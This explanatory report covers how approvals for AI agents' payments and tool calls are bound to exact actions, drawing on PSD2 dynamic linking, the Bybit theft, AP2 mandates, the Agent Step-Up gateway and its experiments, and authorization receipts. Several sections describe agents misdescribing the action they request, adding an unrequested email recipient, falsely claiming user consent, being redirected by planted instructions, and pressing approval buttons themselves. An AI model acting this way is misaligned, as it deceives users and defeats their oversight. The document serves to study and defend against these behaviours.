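Article 5 requires banks to protect the information displayed to the payer as well as the code. They must keep that information confidential, authentic and intact from when they generate the code until the payer uses it, which makes simple methods harder to justify. *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking*, a question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA), concerns whether a bank can send the payment details and the code together in a text message. Such a message lets the payer check the amount and the payee, but the bank has to protect both on the way to the phone. Even then, if Marta's assistant can read her text messages, it can read the code and submit it without her, which makes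 the approval in-band.

For a batch of payments, the code need only be specific to the total and the payees, not to each payee's share. If Marta approved 50 euros for the tuner and 200 for a plumber in one batch, a code that met only this minimum would still match if the two amounts were swapped, so the bank would need another way to detect the swap.

PSD2's successors, a directive (PSD3) and a regulation (PSR), are close to adoption. The payments specialist Matt Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council of the EU adopted its positions on both on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament still has to hold its second reading. The PSR will govern strong customer authentication. Most of the new technical standards are due 12 to 18 months after the PSR enters into force, according to PwC (2026), and the regulation will apply after 21 months, according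 to the law firm HSF Kramer. Article 5 will therefore probably remain the working rule until at least late 2028.

### Valid signatures on a transaction that nobody saw

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI gave that figure five days later and blamed North Korea for the theft. The wallet required several authorized people to sign using separate devices, and their signatures were valid.

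Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, wrote on the day of the theft that all the signers had seen an interface showing the correct address. They believed they were approving a routine transfer between two of the exchange's own wallets. But the message they signed changed the program that controlled the wallet.

This approval was correctly bound to the message, because the right people signed exactly the message that ran, but they were wrong about what it would do. Dynamic linking's ban on later changes would have made no difference, since nobody changed the message after they approved it.

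Having several signers gave little protection, because they all relied on the same interface. Suppose three people each overlook one bad transaction in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook only one in a thousand. But a false display misleads everyone who relies on it, so a third signature may add almost nothing to the first. (The agents Doug and Mira had a similar problem when both checked their owner's identity through the same Discord account.)

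The missing safeguard was a display, independent of the shared interface, that showed each signer what the message would do. This principle, called "what you see is what you sign", requires that the signing device compute its display from the same data it signs and that the person be able to understand the result. Signing devices often have their own small screens, but for a complicated transaction many can show only a digest or raw data, which meets the first requirement but not the second. Weng's Consent Integrity applies the same principle to the commands of coding agents.

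An ordinary payment is much easier to display, but for a purchase the display also needs to cover the goods.

### How AP2 divides up a purchase

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Google published the first version in 2025. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026, according to *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of the protocol (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026). The FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its login standards, is taking over work on the specification.

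AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* starts from the problem that existing payment systems assume a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent buys instead, the merchant and the bank can't tell whether the user authorized this purchase or the agent misunderstood the request. The documentation also assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

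The protocol assigns the work to five roles, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

| Role | What it does | May a language model run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the goods, fills the cart, writes the approval request | Expected |
| Merchant | Supplies the goods and checks that the agent may buy these items | Yes |
| Credential provider | Supplies the means of payment and limits it to what the user authorized | Yes |
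| Merchant payment processor | Takes the payment and checks that the authorization covers this purchase | Yes |
| Trusted surface | Shows the request to the user and obtains consent | No |

Ordinary code has to carry out the checks, even in a role that a model runs. The trusted surface could be a bank's app, a digital wallet, a browser, the phone's operating system, or a part of the shopping agent's own app that no model runs. AP2 lets one company hold several or all of the roles.

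A mandate in AP2 is a signed record of what the user has authorized. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the payee, the amount and the payment method, and goes to the credential provider and the payment processor. The two are separate so that companies that only handle the payment don't see what the user is buying.

A digest ties the two together. The merchant signs the finished checkout, a document that lists the items and the price, and both mandates contain the digest of that document:

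*checkout hash = transaction ID = digest(merchant-signed checkout)*

A payment mandate for a pair of shoes therefore can't pay for a different order. In a dispute, the shared digest also shows that the two mandates belong to the same purchase.

Each kind of mandate can be closed or open. A closed mandate authorizes one finished purchase. An open mandate sets limits within which the agent may complete a purchase later.

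### Buying a pair of shoes with Marta present

AP2's documentation uses the example of gold sneakers that cost $199. If Marta wants them and is there to approve the purchase, it goes like this:

1. The assistant finds the shoes and fills a cart. The merchant signs the checkout, which also includes the delivery and return terms.
2. The assistant selects one of Marta's cards through the credential provider. It writes the contents of a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate and sends them to the trusted surface.
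3. The trusted surface shows Marta the contents and asks for her fingerprint. If she consents, it signs both mandates and returns them to the assistant.
4. The assistant takes the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The assistant sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the checkout it signed.
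6. The payment processor checks that the payment mandate matches the checkout, then takes the money. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

The assistant writes the request and carries almost every message, but it can't change the order after Marta approves it without invalidating a signature or a digest. This extends the protection of dynamic linking to the goods. The protection depends on the trusted surface displaying the mandates faithfully. In one of the documentation's sample requests, the agent supplies the text for the confirmation screen separately from the mandates to be signed, so the wallet would have to check that the two match.

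AP2's designers acknowledge that a user who is present often doesn't need the full protocol. The merchant can usually send the order straight to the trusted surface, as in ordinary online shopping, and leave the agent out of the approval. AP2 is more useful when the user is away.

### Buying the same shoes in Marta's absence

Suppose the shoes cost $240 today and Marta asks the assistant to buy them once the price is $200 or less. In this case, she approves the purchase before the merchant has created the order.

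1. The assistant writes two open mandates. Together they allow one pair of these shoes, from this merchant, for no more than $200. They also contain the assistant's public key, so nobody else can use them.
2. The trusted surface shows Marta these limits, asks for her fingerprint and signs the open mandates. Marta can now leave.
3. The price falls to $199. The assistant fills a cart, and the merchant signs the checkout.
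4. The assistant writes the closed mandates and signs them with its own key.
5. It presents the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks that the payment stays within Marta's limits. The merchant does the same for the goods, using the checkout mandates.
6. If both checks succeed, the payment goes through as before.

If a checker doesn't recognize a limit, the check fails. The merchant or the credential provider can then ask for Marta to return and approve the finished order, which makes it a purchase with the user present.

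| Document | Who signs it when Marta is present | Who signs it when Marta is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Finished checkout | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates | Nobody; the purchase doesn't use them | Marta's key or the agent provider's key, after she approves the limits |
| Closed mandates | Marta's key or the agent provider's key, after she approves the order | The assistant's key |
| Checkout receipt | Merchant | Merchant |
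| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Payment processor |

When Marta is absent, her signature covers the limits but not the $199 order, which the assistant signs. The merchant and the credential provider have to infer her consent from both signatures and their own comparison of the order with the limits.

Single use is also harder to enforce with an open mandate than with a closed one. An agent may not use an open mandate for another order until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. AP2's documentation suggests that ordinary code should hold the agent's key and check each mandate before signing it, and it requires that the receipts be protected from the agent's language model. Credential providers, payment networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but the security rules don't require them to. If the assistant's software allowed a second order and nobody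 else kept track, Marta could receive two pairs of shoes and be charged $398.

Users can allow repeated purchases by adding a frequency, a maximum number of uses and a total budget to the mandate. Whoever checks the mandate then also has to keep a running total, because an agent limited to $50 per order could otherwise exceed the budget by placing many orders.

### What the user can't know in advance

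An open mandate resembles a standing grant. It is much narrower than "allow all later commands that match", but Marta still has to predict what will matter to her when the order is ready.

Marta's shoe purchase is a favourable case, because she knows the product and the only open question is when the price will fall. Even so, the standard limits for a checkout mandate cover only the merchants and the items. The signed checkout in the documentation's example includes 30-day returns, but Marta couldn't use any of the standard limits to require them. If the shop stopped accepting returns before the price fell, the order could still pass every check. AP2 allows new types of limit, so this gap could be closed.

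An upper limit on the price also removes the user's chance to object to anything below it. If Marta had approved up to 60 euros for the tuner, the assistant could have paid the 8-euro late fee without overstepping. She might be happy with that, but the mandate would also allow an unfair charge of the same size.

Another of the documentation's examples is much harder to express. A user wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, near the main stage, for no more than $1,000 in total. The quantity and price are easy to write as limits, but "near the main stage" is not, because the standard item limit lists acceptable product numbers and the tickets may not have any yet. Either the merchant has to bring the user back, who could miss out on the tickets as a result, or the agent has to judge what counts as near.

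In AP2, the agent turns the user's words into limits. AP2's designers describe the agent first repeating back what it thinks the user wants, and the user confirming. The trusted surface then displays the proposed limits. This display is better evidence than the agent's restatement because it shows the limits that the merchant and the credential provider will enforce. But as with capabilities, the later checks won't catch a mistake in the limits. Aviv and colleagues allow for this. Under their security requirements, verifiers must enforce the limits, but the requirements don't assume that the limits faithfully represent what the user meant.

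An item in an open mandate has both a product number and a title. The merchant's check uses only the number, but Marta will read the title, so her screen could describe one product while the limit permits another. To prevent this, the trusted surface should look up the number with the merchant. This is less of a concern when Marta is present, because the merchant has already signed a checkout that contains both.

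AP2's designers have good reasons to accept some of these drawbacks. People want agents that can wait for a price to fall or buy tickets the moment sales open, and an approval prompt at three in the morning would defeat the purpose. Without a standard for advance consent, users would probably just give agents their card details. An open mandate at least limits the damage. The designers argue that enforcing the limits keeps the worst case "strictly bounded", even if planted text misleads the agent into a poor purchase. This seems right for money, since a single order of shoes can cost Marta at most $200, however badly the assistant behaves.

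To reduce the risk over time, AP2 also recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish. The mandates in the shoe example last one hour, which is too short if the price takes three weeks to fall, so the most convenient uses need the longest-lived mandates. The documentation also recommends that the shopping agent notify the user and provide a way to manage active mandates, but this puts the controls in the same product whose behaviour the user may want to stop. A separate wallet could also offer these controls, but the specification treats that as out of scope.

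### Advance consent and the European rule

Dynamic linking is hard to reconcile with open mandates. Article 5 requires a code specific to one amount and one payee. An open mandate may allow any price up to $200 and list several merchants. A closed mandate contains the exact amount and payee, but the assistant signs it if Marta is absent.

The regulation has one provision for amounts that aren't final. When a customer agrees to let a merchant block an exact sum on a card, as hotels often ask, the code is specific to the blocked amount. The customer still approves one definite sum for a known payee, although the arrangement resembles a price ceiling.

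When an agent buys something because the customer asked for it, the purchase doesn't count as a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT) under the Council's text for the PSR, according to *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026). Merchants use MITs to charge customers who aren't present, for example for a subscription, without fresh authentication each time. On this reading, companies can't treat an agent's purchases in the same way. A customer could still give a standing mandate to the merchant itself, but an open AP2 mandate gives authority to the customer's agent.

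Other exemptions exist, such as for small payments, and the PSR's technical standards are still to come. But for many European purchases, the assistant will probably be able to find the shoes and fill the cart on its own, while the bank will still require Marta to approve the $199 payment. AP2 can handle this because a bank or merchant can send the user back to a trusted surface to complete a check. This would be less convenient for Marta, but she would again get to decide on the actual order.

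### When the agent's provider signs for the user

AP2 refers to mandates as user-signed, but the user's own key need not have signed them. The protocol allows two arrangements.

In the User Credential model, a separate issuer gives the user a digital credential, which the trusted surface holds. After Marta consents, the trusted surface signs the mandate with the credential's key. Merchants and credential providers trust the issuer to ensure that the surface signs only with her consent.

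In the Trusted Agent Provider model, the company that supplies the assistant also controls the trusted surface. The surface shows Marta the mandate, gets her consent and signs with the company's own key. The merchant or credential provider accepts the signature because the company is on its list of trusted providers.

The designers see advantages in both models. A user credential works with many agents, and nobody has to decide separately whether to trust each agent's maker, but it requires an issuer and some setup before the first purchase. The provider model needs no credential issued in advance and has a simpler chain of trust, but everyone who checks a mandate has to establish trust with every provider. A provider can also issue user credentials itself, combining the two models.

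A signature from Marta's credential shows that someone used her key. The company behind the assistant couldn't have produced that signature alone unless it also controlled the key. A signature from the company shows that the company vouches for Marta's consent. This is a report that she agreed, even though it comes from ordinary software and not from the model.

The difference would matter most in a dispute. Suppose Marta insists that she never approved the shoes. With a user credential, the question is whether somebody else used her phone, or whether its display misled her. With the provider model, the provider's software might also have signed without asking her, and the signature can't rule this out. The provider would have to show its own records, and it would have an interest in the outcome. A fault could also affect many more people, because one key signs for all the provider's users.

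AP2's documentation therefore requires providers to ensure that the agent can neither reach the signing key nor use it without the trusted surface. If the agent could request signatures directly, a provider-signed mandate would be no better evidence of consent than the agent's own statement that "Marta agreed". But a merchant can't tell from the signature whether the provider follows this rule, so it has to rely on the provider's reputation, contracts or an audit.

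The documentation's examples in which the user is absent contain both complications. Their open mandates carry the label of an agent provider's key, and the shopping agent's key signs the closed ones. If one company runs the assistant and the trusted surface and holds both keys, it can produce the entire chain of authorization without anything that only Marta has. The merchant's signature shows that the shoes and the price are real, and the other checks show that the order fits the limits, but none of them shows that Marta set those limits.

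A user credential would fix much of this, because the company couldn't create the open mandate alone. It wouldn't prevent a misleading display, which deceived the signers at Bybit even though they controlled their own keys. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine, so they built a testbed. After studying the steps before signing, they concluded that valid mandate signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user intended.

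The provider model is reasonable because it improves on how online shops already charge stored cards, which requires no signature from the customer and leaves card networks to settle disputes afterwards. A signed statement of what the provider showed and what the user accepted is clearly better, because the provider can't later deny having made it. This may well be enough for a pair of shoes, but for larger sums a bank could insist on a user credential and a display that the agent's provider doesn't control.

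## A gateway that shows the true action and has the user's phone sign it

An agent can usually send an email, delete a folder or run a shell command without going through an intermediary such as a bank. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues presented Agent Step-Up, a gateway that acts as that intermediary for any tool call. ("Step-up" is the security term for requiring extra proof before a risky action.) They built it mainly as a benchmark to measure which safeguards matter and which existing products have them.

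Their criterion requires that compromising the agent not be enough to produce an approval, and that the approval commit to the exact action that runs. A one-time code on Marta's phone shows why the first requirement isn't sufficient by itself. Her assistant can't invent the code, but once she types it into the chat, the assistant could use it to release a different payment, because the code isn't tied to a specific payment.

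The researchers break the criterion down into seven properties:

1. The agent can't read, forge, answer, alter or reuse the approval.
2. The user's device signs the digest of an action, and only the action with that digest can run.
3. Each approval expires and leads to at most one execution.
4. Trusted software computes everything on the approval screen from the action, except for one area labelled as the agent's own text. Two different actions never produce the same screen.
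5. Anyone who has the user's public key can check which digest the user's device signed.
6. A standing grant covers only actions that match what the user approved, apart from details that the grant explicitly leaves open within a limit.
7. The agent can't get an approval simply by asking many times.

### What a passkey signs

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces a password. When Marta registers one with a website, her phone creates the pair, keeps the secret key and gives the site the public key. To log her in, the site sends a value called a challenge. Marta unlocks the passkey with her fingerprint or a PIN, and the phone signs the challenge. The browser supplies the site's address, so a user can't be talked into using a passkey on the wrong site (Ganesan, 2026, *Agent Authenticator*). Passkeys are built on the WebAuthn standard, whose third version became a formal recommendation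 of W3C, the web's standards body, on 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*.

Agent Step-Up computes the challenge from the proposed action, so the user can sign that action with an ordinary passkey and needs no new hardware. Its weakness is that the phone signs the challenge without showing the action, so Marta sees only what the approval page shows her.

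### An email with one recipient too many

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent prepares the email but adds a second recipient, and its description leaves the addition out. Agent Step-Up handles the call in seven steps:

1. The agent sends the call to the gateway, optionally with an explanation. It can't send the email itself, because only the gateway holds the login for the mail server.
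2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, the descriptor, which lists the tool, every argument and every recipient. It writes file paths in full and addresses in lower case, so that different spellings of one action give the same result. The agent's explanation stays out of the descriptor.
3. The gateway computes the descriptor's digest and consults its policy, which can allow the call, refuse it or require approval.
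4. If the policy requires approval, the gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent only a reference number.
5. The user opens the gateway's approval page on their phone. It shows a card drawn from the descriptor, with both recipients in the title.
6. If the user approves, the phone's passkey signs the challenge and returns the signature directly to the gateway.
7. The agent comes back with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored action. If the agent sends the arguments again and they differ, nothing runs.

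With *H* standing for SHA-256, a common function for computing digests, the two values are

*digest = H(descriptor)*

*challenge = H(purpose, digest, reference number, random value, digest of any standing grant)*

The reference number and the random value tie the signature to this one request. The agent carries only the reference number, which authorizes nothing without the user's signature.

Kodathala and colleagues gave both versions of the request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email when given the agent's description and refused it when given the card. One model's stated reason for approving was "The action matches the user's request exactly", but when given the card it cited a recipient the user had never requested.

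The card follows fixed rules. It lists every recipient and account, makes every character visible, separates names the agent chose from the gateway's own labels, and flags embedded program code. The agent's explanation appears in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

The user can also tick "allow similar" to create a standing grant. The gateway builds the grant from the approved action, and the passkey signs it as part of the challenge. A grant can let an amount vary up to a cap and free text vary up to a set length, but the recipient, account, file path and web address must stay the same. It covers one tool in one session, for a limited time and number of uses. Even when a grant applies, the gateway by default requires a new approval once a user's actions, excluding reads, exceed five or total more than $200 within ten minutes.

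The researchers acknowledge that few of these parts are new. They name SUDP, a protocol for delegating the use of secrets, as the closest earlier design, and Microsoft has specified a similar one. The gateway in Kodathala's earlier work, *aiAuthZ* (2026), checked who was speaking and which calls the rules allowed, but it had no step for a human to approve a particular action.

### What the formal proof establishes

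Kodathala and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. In the model, the agent chooses every call and every word of explanation, sees all the gateway's replies and all the signatures, and can send the gateway any message. The proofs hold for any number of sessions and use three assumptions:

- The approver judges the action by what the gateway put on the card and gives no weight to what the agent wrote.
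- Enrollment is closed, meaning that only the person holding the device can register a user's first passkey. Agent Step-Up requires a one-time token for this, which reaches the user outside the agent's channels.
- The page that shows the card is honest, meaning that it asks the phone to sign the same action that it displays.

Not every result depends on all three.

| What Tamarin proved | Assumptions it needs |
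|---|---|
| An approval leads to at most one execution | None |
| The user's device signed the digest of the action that ran | Closed enrollment |
| A third party accepts a record only if the user's device signed exactly that record | Closed enrollment |
| The user approved the action that ran | All three |

When the researchers dropped any one assumption, Tamarin found a case in which a guarantee that relied on it failed. Engineers can secure closed enrollment through careful setup, but no protocol can ensure that people read the card. If Marta relies on her assistant's explanation instead, her phone will correctly sign an action that she has misunderstood.

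This design assumes that the page shows the true action. That assumption failed at Bybit, where valid signatures approved a transaction that the signers' interface had misrepresented. For payments, the browser can display the transaction instead of the web page. With Secure Payment Confirmation, the browser shows the transaction in its own dialog and the passkey signs the details, which W3C describes as a way to meet the European rule on dynamic linking. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) was still a draft in July 2026, and it wouldn't help with actions such as sending an email or deleting a folder.

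The proofs cover the protocol, not the roughly 5,600 lines of code that implement it. They assume that the gateway and the phone are trustworthy and that every consequential action goes through the gateway. An agent with its own copy of the mail password, for example, could bypass the gateway.

### Binding and display against a dishonest agent

To measure what each safeguard contributes, Kodathala and colleagues tested the full gateway and eight versions that each lacked some part of it. They ran 27,108 trials on 28 scripted scenarios and also tested 609 combinations of a user's task and a planted instruction from the AgentDojo benchmark.

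The study used simulated approvers with assumed error rates instead of human subjects, so its results compare designs under those assumptions and don't show how often people would catch a bad request.

Binding gave the clearest result. Four scenarios involved an attempt to run an action other than the one the user had approved, or to run the approved action more than once. All four attempts succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session and named no action, but none succeeded with Agent Step-Up. This is expected because the gateway runs only the stored action, but it confirms that the safeguard works without depending on anyone's attention.

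Binding can't help a user who approves the wrong action. In the AgentDojo tests, the agent described the action the user wanted but requested a different one. The table shows how often the different action went through.

| What the approver sees | Approver who compares it with the task | Approver who trusts the agent's text |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 54% | 54% |
| Payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |
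| Full card, with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| Full card, without the explanation | 3% | 5% |

The first approver is better than any person could be, because it compares the card with the gateway's own rendering of the correct action. With this approver, the card removes nearly all the harm, and the remaining 3% comes from actions that the policy allows without asking. With an approver who believes the agent, the full card does not reduce the harm unless it leaves out the agent's text. For that approver, a cruder display of payee and amount works better than the full card with the agent's text, because it contains no explanation to believe.

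Real people presumably fall somewhere between the two. False labels usually misled people in the study by Roesner and colleagues, which is a reason to leave the agent's explanation out of the card or at least keep it collapsed. Users would lose something, because only the agent can explain why it proposed the action. It could give its reasons in the chat, away from the button.

Showing only the payee and the amount can let more unwanted actions through. When the agent described its actions truthfully and the simulated approver sometimes overlooked details, 20% of the unwanted actions got through with the short display and 6% with the full card. An email can do harm through its subject, its text or an additional recipient, and a payment screen has no room to show these.

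### Fifteen models as approvers

Some agents already send their requests to a model instead of a person, so the researchers had 15 current models from nine vendors judge a larger set of requests, with 23 harmful ones and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly unusual. Each model also saw the user's original task.

The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they had only the agent's description, and 98% when they had the card. Every model improved, and the lowest refusal rate for any model rose from 13% to 90%.

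The 30% partly reflects how the researchers wrote the descriptions. Some omitted the harmful detail, and one harmful request had the same description as a harmless one, so no approver could have told them apart. The comparison therefore mainly shows that approvers cannot judge a request reliably without the facts, rather than how good the models' judgement is.

The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when they saw the description. Most of these refusals happened because the test used placeholders, such as "report placeholder", where the text of a message would normally be. The models gave the placeholder as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would be about 2%. The high rate of correct refusals doesn't depend on the placeholders. The models would still have caught 92% of the harmful requests even if every refusal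 that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

For these models, the agent's explanation did no harm when the card was also present. Removing the explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. This is compatible with Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's messages from its classifier, because that classifier reads whole sessions, while these models judged single requests that labeled the explanation as untrusted.

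The tasks also specified exactly what the user wanted, such as which file, recipient and subject line to use, so the results may not apply to ambiguous requests like those that caused problems for Claude Code's classifier.

### Does the approval need a second device?

One version of the gateway showed the same card on the agent's own computer, with no phone or signature. The phone added no measurable benefit over this version, which did as well as the full design in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and simulated approver.

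This was almost certain to happen, because no experiment compromised the computer's display. An agent that can change what appears on the screen, or press the button itself, would defeat a confirmation on that computer. In Hossen's tests, agents in a signed-in browser did press such buttons. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that a second device is worth using when the agent's computer may be compromised or when somebody may later need proof of the approval. That conclusion seems right, but it is supported by the threat model and the proofs, not by the measurements.

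The three exceptions arose because only the full design offered standing grants, not because of the phone. In a scenario where the agent tried to reach a new recipient, the grant cut the success rate from 20% to zero for an approver who sometimes missed details. For a careless approver, who often approved without reading, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one tick also approved the later uses.

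### Repeated requests

An agent that can't forge an approval can still send requests until one is approved. Agent Step-Up allows one pending approval card per session and three per user, merges identical requests, accepts at most six calls a minute from each session, and locks the agent out after three refusals. These limits reduced the success rate of repeated requests from 100% to between 45% and 60% against the approver who sometimes missed details.

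A simple calculation shows why the limits don't help more. If an approver wrongly accepts each bad request with probability *p*, the chance of at least one approval before the third refusal is

*1 − (1 − p)³*

For an approver who misses one bad request in five, this comes to about 49%. A stricter lockout would lower that figure, but it would also stop honest agents sooner, for instance when a user refuses several drafts of an email.

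Asking the user to approve fewer actions helps only if the gateway still asks about the right ones. In a simulation of ten-task sessions, where each prompt made the user more likely to approve the next one carelessly, 35% of attacks succeeded when the gateway asked about everything and 62% when it asked about nothing. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, 31% succeeded, mostly through actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so these results don't establish which policy is best.

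In one scenario, the policy skipped the approval because the agent had claimed that the user requested the action. This is the same problem as relayed consent, but it occurs before the user is asked. A gateway that ignores the agent's claims about whether the user approved an action should also ignore them when deciding whether to ask for approval.

### How ten agent runtimes handle approval

Developers usually build agents with a runtime, a software library that runs the model's tool calls and can pause for approval. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes. They tested nine by running them, but only read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the nine, smolagents, had no built-in approval, and two others each had two approval mechanisms, which the researchers assessed separately.

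| Property | Finding |
|---|---|
| Independence from the agent | In every runtime tested with an approval mechanism, the approval code ran inside the agent's own process |
| Binding | Of eight mechanisms tested, three bound the approval to the action, one did so partly and four did not |
| Single use | Two mechanisms asked again for every call; in five, restoring an earlier saved state made a used approval valid again |
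| Trusted rendering | Only OpenClaw supplied a card that cleaned up the text; the others left the display to the developer |
| Verifiable record | No runtime produced an approval record that a third party could verify |
| Limits on repeated requests | None of the seven mechanisms tested had any |

The results for independence, rendering and records come from reading code and documentation rather than from tests.

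The OpenAI Agents SDK, the code-approval step in AutoGen and MCP's Python SDK passed the binding test. Google's ADK partly passed. It rejected mismatched confirmations, but software with write access to its stored sessions could change what ran. LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and an approval hook in CrewAI failed, though the researchers rated the CrewAI gap as minor. An earlier study by Arun Kumar had reported that Agno lacked the binding up to version 3.0.9, and the audit found that version 3.1.3, the latest release tested, still lacked it.

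These results apply to the approval mechanisms as documented. A careful developer could add a trusted card, an expiry and a separate service for resuming paused work. But a developer who only switches on the pause gets much less protection than one would expect from the word "approval". The audit didn't cover proprietary coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

### AP2, MCP and Microsoft's design

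The researchers also tested AP2, MCP's form mode and the design in Architecture Decision Record 0030 of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. This design specifies how the toolkit ties an approval to an action. The toolkit is an open-source project for checking tool calls against a policy before they run. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* explains that MCP has no built-in point for such a check.

Microsoft's was the strongest of the outside designs. Its digest covers the whole action, an approval works only once, and the gateway refuses if anything has changed. It also doesn't count a model's advice as human approval, so an agent's report that Marta agreed could never satisfy the human stage. However, the module doesn't limit the number of waiting requests (it accepted 50), because Microsoft leaves limits to the surrounding software. It also writes some numbers differently from the common standard,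 so a verifier written in another programming language might reject a valid approval, which is inconvenient but safe.

AP2's checks also rejected every attempt in the tests to make a mandate cover a different payment. The weaknesses were outside the mandate itself. AP2's sample approval card shows the payee's name, while the mandate binds the payee's identifier, so two payees with the same name would look identical on the card. AP2 also leaves the developer's software to keep the running total for a budget.

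MCP's form mode had neither trusted rendering nor an answer bound to the action. The client receives whatever text the server wrote, and in one test two payments with different payees and amounts produced identical requests. The server keeps the call's arguments, so nobody else can alter them after the user accepts. MCP therefore passed the audit's binding test, even though the user's answer doesn't identify any action. The audit didn't cover URL mode.

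In all three, binding was much better than display. Engineers can add binding once and test it automatically, but a good display depends on what each action means to the person reading it.

### What an authorization receipt proves

A signed approval is also useful if somebody later disputes it. Agent Step-Up keeps each one as a receipt that anyone can check offline with the user's public key. A common format would let other organizations do the same, and *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes one. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, the body that standardizes internet protocols, and doesn't represent an IETF consensus.

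As in Agent Step-Up, the approver's passkey signs a challenge computed from the exact action. The signed data also identifies the policy that required approval and the service that should accept the approval, and it includes an expiry time. After the approval is used, the full receipt adds a record of that use and proof that the receipt is in a tamper-evident log. Refusals are signed too, so an approver can later prove they refused.

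| What a valid receipt proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A key registered under the approver's name signed this exact action | Whether the key belongs to that person |
| The required number of approvers signed, and the agent wasn't one of them | Whether one person controlled several keys, or the approvers colluded |
| One system recorded the approval as used | Whether an unconnected system accepted the same approval |
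| The log's operator included the receipt in a signed version of the log | Whether the operator showed other people a different version |

A receipt also doesn't prove that the approver understood the action, that the action was legal or safe, or that it took place. Schrock calls the receipt "evidence, not authorization", because the service still has to apply its own current rules. For example, the receipt would still be valid if the approver cancelled the key an hour after signing.

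The first gap in the table corresponds to the assumption of closed enrollment. A directory must record which key belongs to whom. If the company that runs the approval service controls the directory alone, that company decides whose signature counts as Marta's. The draft therefore requires the approvers' employer to sign the directory, or a second party to confirm each new key. It also covers older systems in which the operator holds the approver's key and signs on their behalf. Receipts from these systems must carry a label, and verifiers should treat them as the operator's statement, much like an AP2 mandate signed by the agent's provider.

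Schrock considers a misleading display the most serious risk in the protocol. The approver's software must derive the displayed action from the data it asks the key to sign, but the basic receipt can't prove that it did. An optional addition includes a digest of the displayed text so a verifier can compare the text with the action. The digest can't prove that the text appeared on the screen or that anyone read it. For the most valuable actions, the draft requires a second display, outside the approval service's control, to show the important details.

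The agent may add a reason of up to 280 characters for requesting approval. The approver's software must show the reason as plain text and label it as unverified, and no policy may relax its requirements because of what the reason says. The receipt proves that the reason was part of what the approver signed, but not that it was true.

A signature also can't show how much attention the approver paid. The draft recommends reserving signed approvals for rare, high-risk actions and monitoring how quickly people sign and how often they refuse. It also suggests drills, with the approvers' consent, in which the display doesn't match the action, to test whether they read what they sign. The tests of Agent Step-Up lack this kind of evidence about people.

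How much protection a receipt gives depends on who checks it and when. The draft distinguishes three arrangements. In the strongest, the service that performs the action verifies the approval first, so the agent cannot bypass the check. In the middle one, a layer between the agent and the service enforces the approval, which protects against a mistaken or misled agent but not against whoever runs that layer. In the weakest, the action goes ahead regardless and the receipt is only a record. Agent Step-Up normally uses the middle arrangement, although it can also issue a short-lived token for the service itself to check.

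Ganesan proposes moving the check to the services. Each agent would get its own key for each service, kept in secure hardware that the model can't reach, and a mandate signed with the user's passkey would limit what the key can do. The user's phone would separately sign each high-risk action, and the service would verify both signatures before granting access. Marta's mail provider could then refuse an email that lacked her approval, even if her assistant's software had failed to ask for it.

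The proposal is a design that has not yet been implemented or tested with users, and it needs services to accept a new kind of login. The FIDO Alliance, whose members developed passkeys, may provide some of the groundwork for that. It is developing standards for "verifiable user instructions", which would let users authorize an agent's actions without handing over their credentials.
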